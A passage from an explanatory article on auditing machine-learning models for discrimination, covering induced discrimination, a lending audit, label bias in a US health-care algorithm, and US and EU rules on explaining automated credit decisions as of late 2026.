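But the inspector would also identify everyone's group from the explanations of the corrected test, where the score for membership is −5 or +5. It would flag any feature that differs between groups, including one the lender has a good reason to use. Its result is stronger evidence that the groups' explanations differ than that the model is unfair.

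Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) try to separate a proxy's legitimate influence from the influence it gains when developers remove a protected attribute. They define direct discrimination as a direct causal effect of the protected attribute on the decision, and induced discrimination as a change in the influence of other features associated with that attribute. For example, suppose living in the South lowers a credit score by 2 points in a model that includes ethnicity, but by 10 points after the lender deletes ethnicity and retrains. The additional 8 points would be induced discrimination. Using SHAP and a causal measure, Grabowicz and colleagues found that leading methods for training fair models can induce discrimination.

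### An audit of 20,000 loan applications

An audit can find unequal outcomes without any attributions. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of loans defaulted within a year. The models did not use sensitive attributes. The table compares their accuracy with the approval rate of a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group, divided by the rate of the comparison group:

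| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Both uncorrected models failed the 80% rule. At a ratio of 0.67, a lender that approved 60% of the comparison group would approve about 40% of the marginalised group. The logistic regression also approved good borrowers from the marginalised group 16.5 percentage points less often than other good borrowers.

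Logistic regression is a simple model whose weights people can read directly, but that did not prevent the disparity. One correction, adversarial debiasing, trains a model so that a second model cannot easily guess a person's group from its output. Another correction, which gives some training examples more weight, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011. Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume. That is reasonable for this lender, but other lenders' data could give different results.

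### When the label is the problem

The best-known case of a wrong label involves a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the model's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The extra-care programme automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

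The model used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, the following year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

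Feature scores alone would not have revealed this. A high score for last year's costs or a serious diagnosis would look sensible in a model that predicts costs, and race could not receive a score. Permutation importance and SAGE would not have helped either, because they measure errors against the same cost label.

Comparing selection rates could have been even more misleading. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the yearly patient records but 17.7% of the patients selected automatically, so the model seemed to favour them. The researchers found the bias because they had an independent measure of health. When they simulated replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until both groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

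They also trained new models on different labels, leaving out race each time:

| Label the model predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained on the new label was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme's purpose is to save money. Choosing a label therefore partly means deciding what the programme is for.

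Later work has tried to detect such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests the AEquity method on the same problem, using 1,024 patients balanced by race. The paper compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels, and reports that a small sample was enough to pick the least biased one. Someone still has to think of a better label and collect it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of input features affects the same case. The choice matters because a feature can improve a forecast of costs by revealing who has good access to care.

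### What the law required in late 2026

Laws on explaining decisions are separate from laws on discrimination. A lender can give an accurate reason for each refusal and still refuse one group far more often than another.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If a single factor such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. According to the comment, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

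The interpretation does not mention SHAP or require any particular method. It accepts two ways of choosing reasons for a credit-scoring system, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. One accepted way is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. For a scorecard that adds up points, this is the same calculation as a Shapley value with marginal removal and all applicants as the reference data:

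| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Difference, and Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Income | 30 | 25 | +5 |

The other accepted method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, which amounts to choosing different reference data. SHAP therefore seems acceptable for a simple scorecard if the lender uses suitable reference data. A neural network does not give separate points for each factor, so it is much less clear what would count as a "substantially similar" result.

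The notice doesn't have to help the applicant get a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms and to the sample forms lenders use. It explained in 2023 that lenders had to give specific reasons even if a black-box model made them hard to identify. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the list in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not repeal the requirement to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and its regulation.

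The rules on unequal outcomes changed more. A final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and amended the provisions on disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which is critical of the rule, says it removed the "effects test" that had been in the regulation since 1977. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports the CFPB's view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintentional disparate impact, but notes that the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws are unchanged. On the CFPB's reading, the 60-point gap in the district example would not by itself violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but a mortgage lender could still face a claim under another law.

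The European Union's main ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that EU data protection law entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

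The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation or a responsiveness score can show this, but a list of SHAP scores generally cannot, so a company that sends only SHAP scores might not give the kind of explanation the Court had in mind. The judgment does not require SHAP or approve it by name.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates another right to an explanation, for people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not specify a technical method, so SHAP is not required and may not be enough. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

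Under the Act's original text, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, but it did list the section that defines a high-risk system, and Article 86 depends on that definition. An applicant refused a loan in late 2026 would need to check the Act's amended wording before relying on the Article 86 right. The right of access to personal data in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case does not depend on these dates.

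### What an audit should measure

A model's owner can remove signs of discrimination from the model's attributions while barely changing its decisions, so an auditor needs access to the decisions. The auditor also needs to know or estimate people's group membership, even if the model is not allowed to use it.

The basic measurements are each group's approval rate and error rates, with a margin of error. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of approval and the auditor looks at a group of 20 people. Fewer than eight will be approved about 13% of the time by chance alone, which would put the group below the 80% rule's threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore recommends tests that adjust to the size of the group. These tests can also show when a group is too small to support any conclusion.

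Error rates are harder to measure in lending, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An auditor might use the applicant's repayment record with other lenders, or ask the lender to approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Without such evidence, the auditor can calculate error rates only for approved applicants.

The auditor should also compare the label with an independent measure of what the organisation wants to know, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared patients' healthcare costs with how ill they were. For a hiring model, the auditor could check whether men and women with the same predicted score later perform equally well in the job.

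To test for unequal treatment, the auditor can change the protected attribute or a suspected proxy and run the model again. In the district example, changing only the group changes no decisions, but moving an applicant from South to North turns a refusal into an approval. Kusner and Loftus describe a similar experiment with health professionals, who receive two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that most aspects of ethnicity cannot be changed as easily as a name, so such tests can underestimate discrimination.

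Finally, the auditor can compare people who are alike in the features that the organisation may legitimately use. If members of one group still do worse, those features do not explain the gap. Deciding which features are legitimate is a legal and moral judgement. If the district counts as legitimate, the auditor will find no gap between comparable people, even if the model approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other overall.
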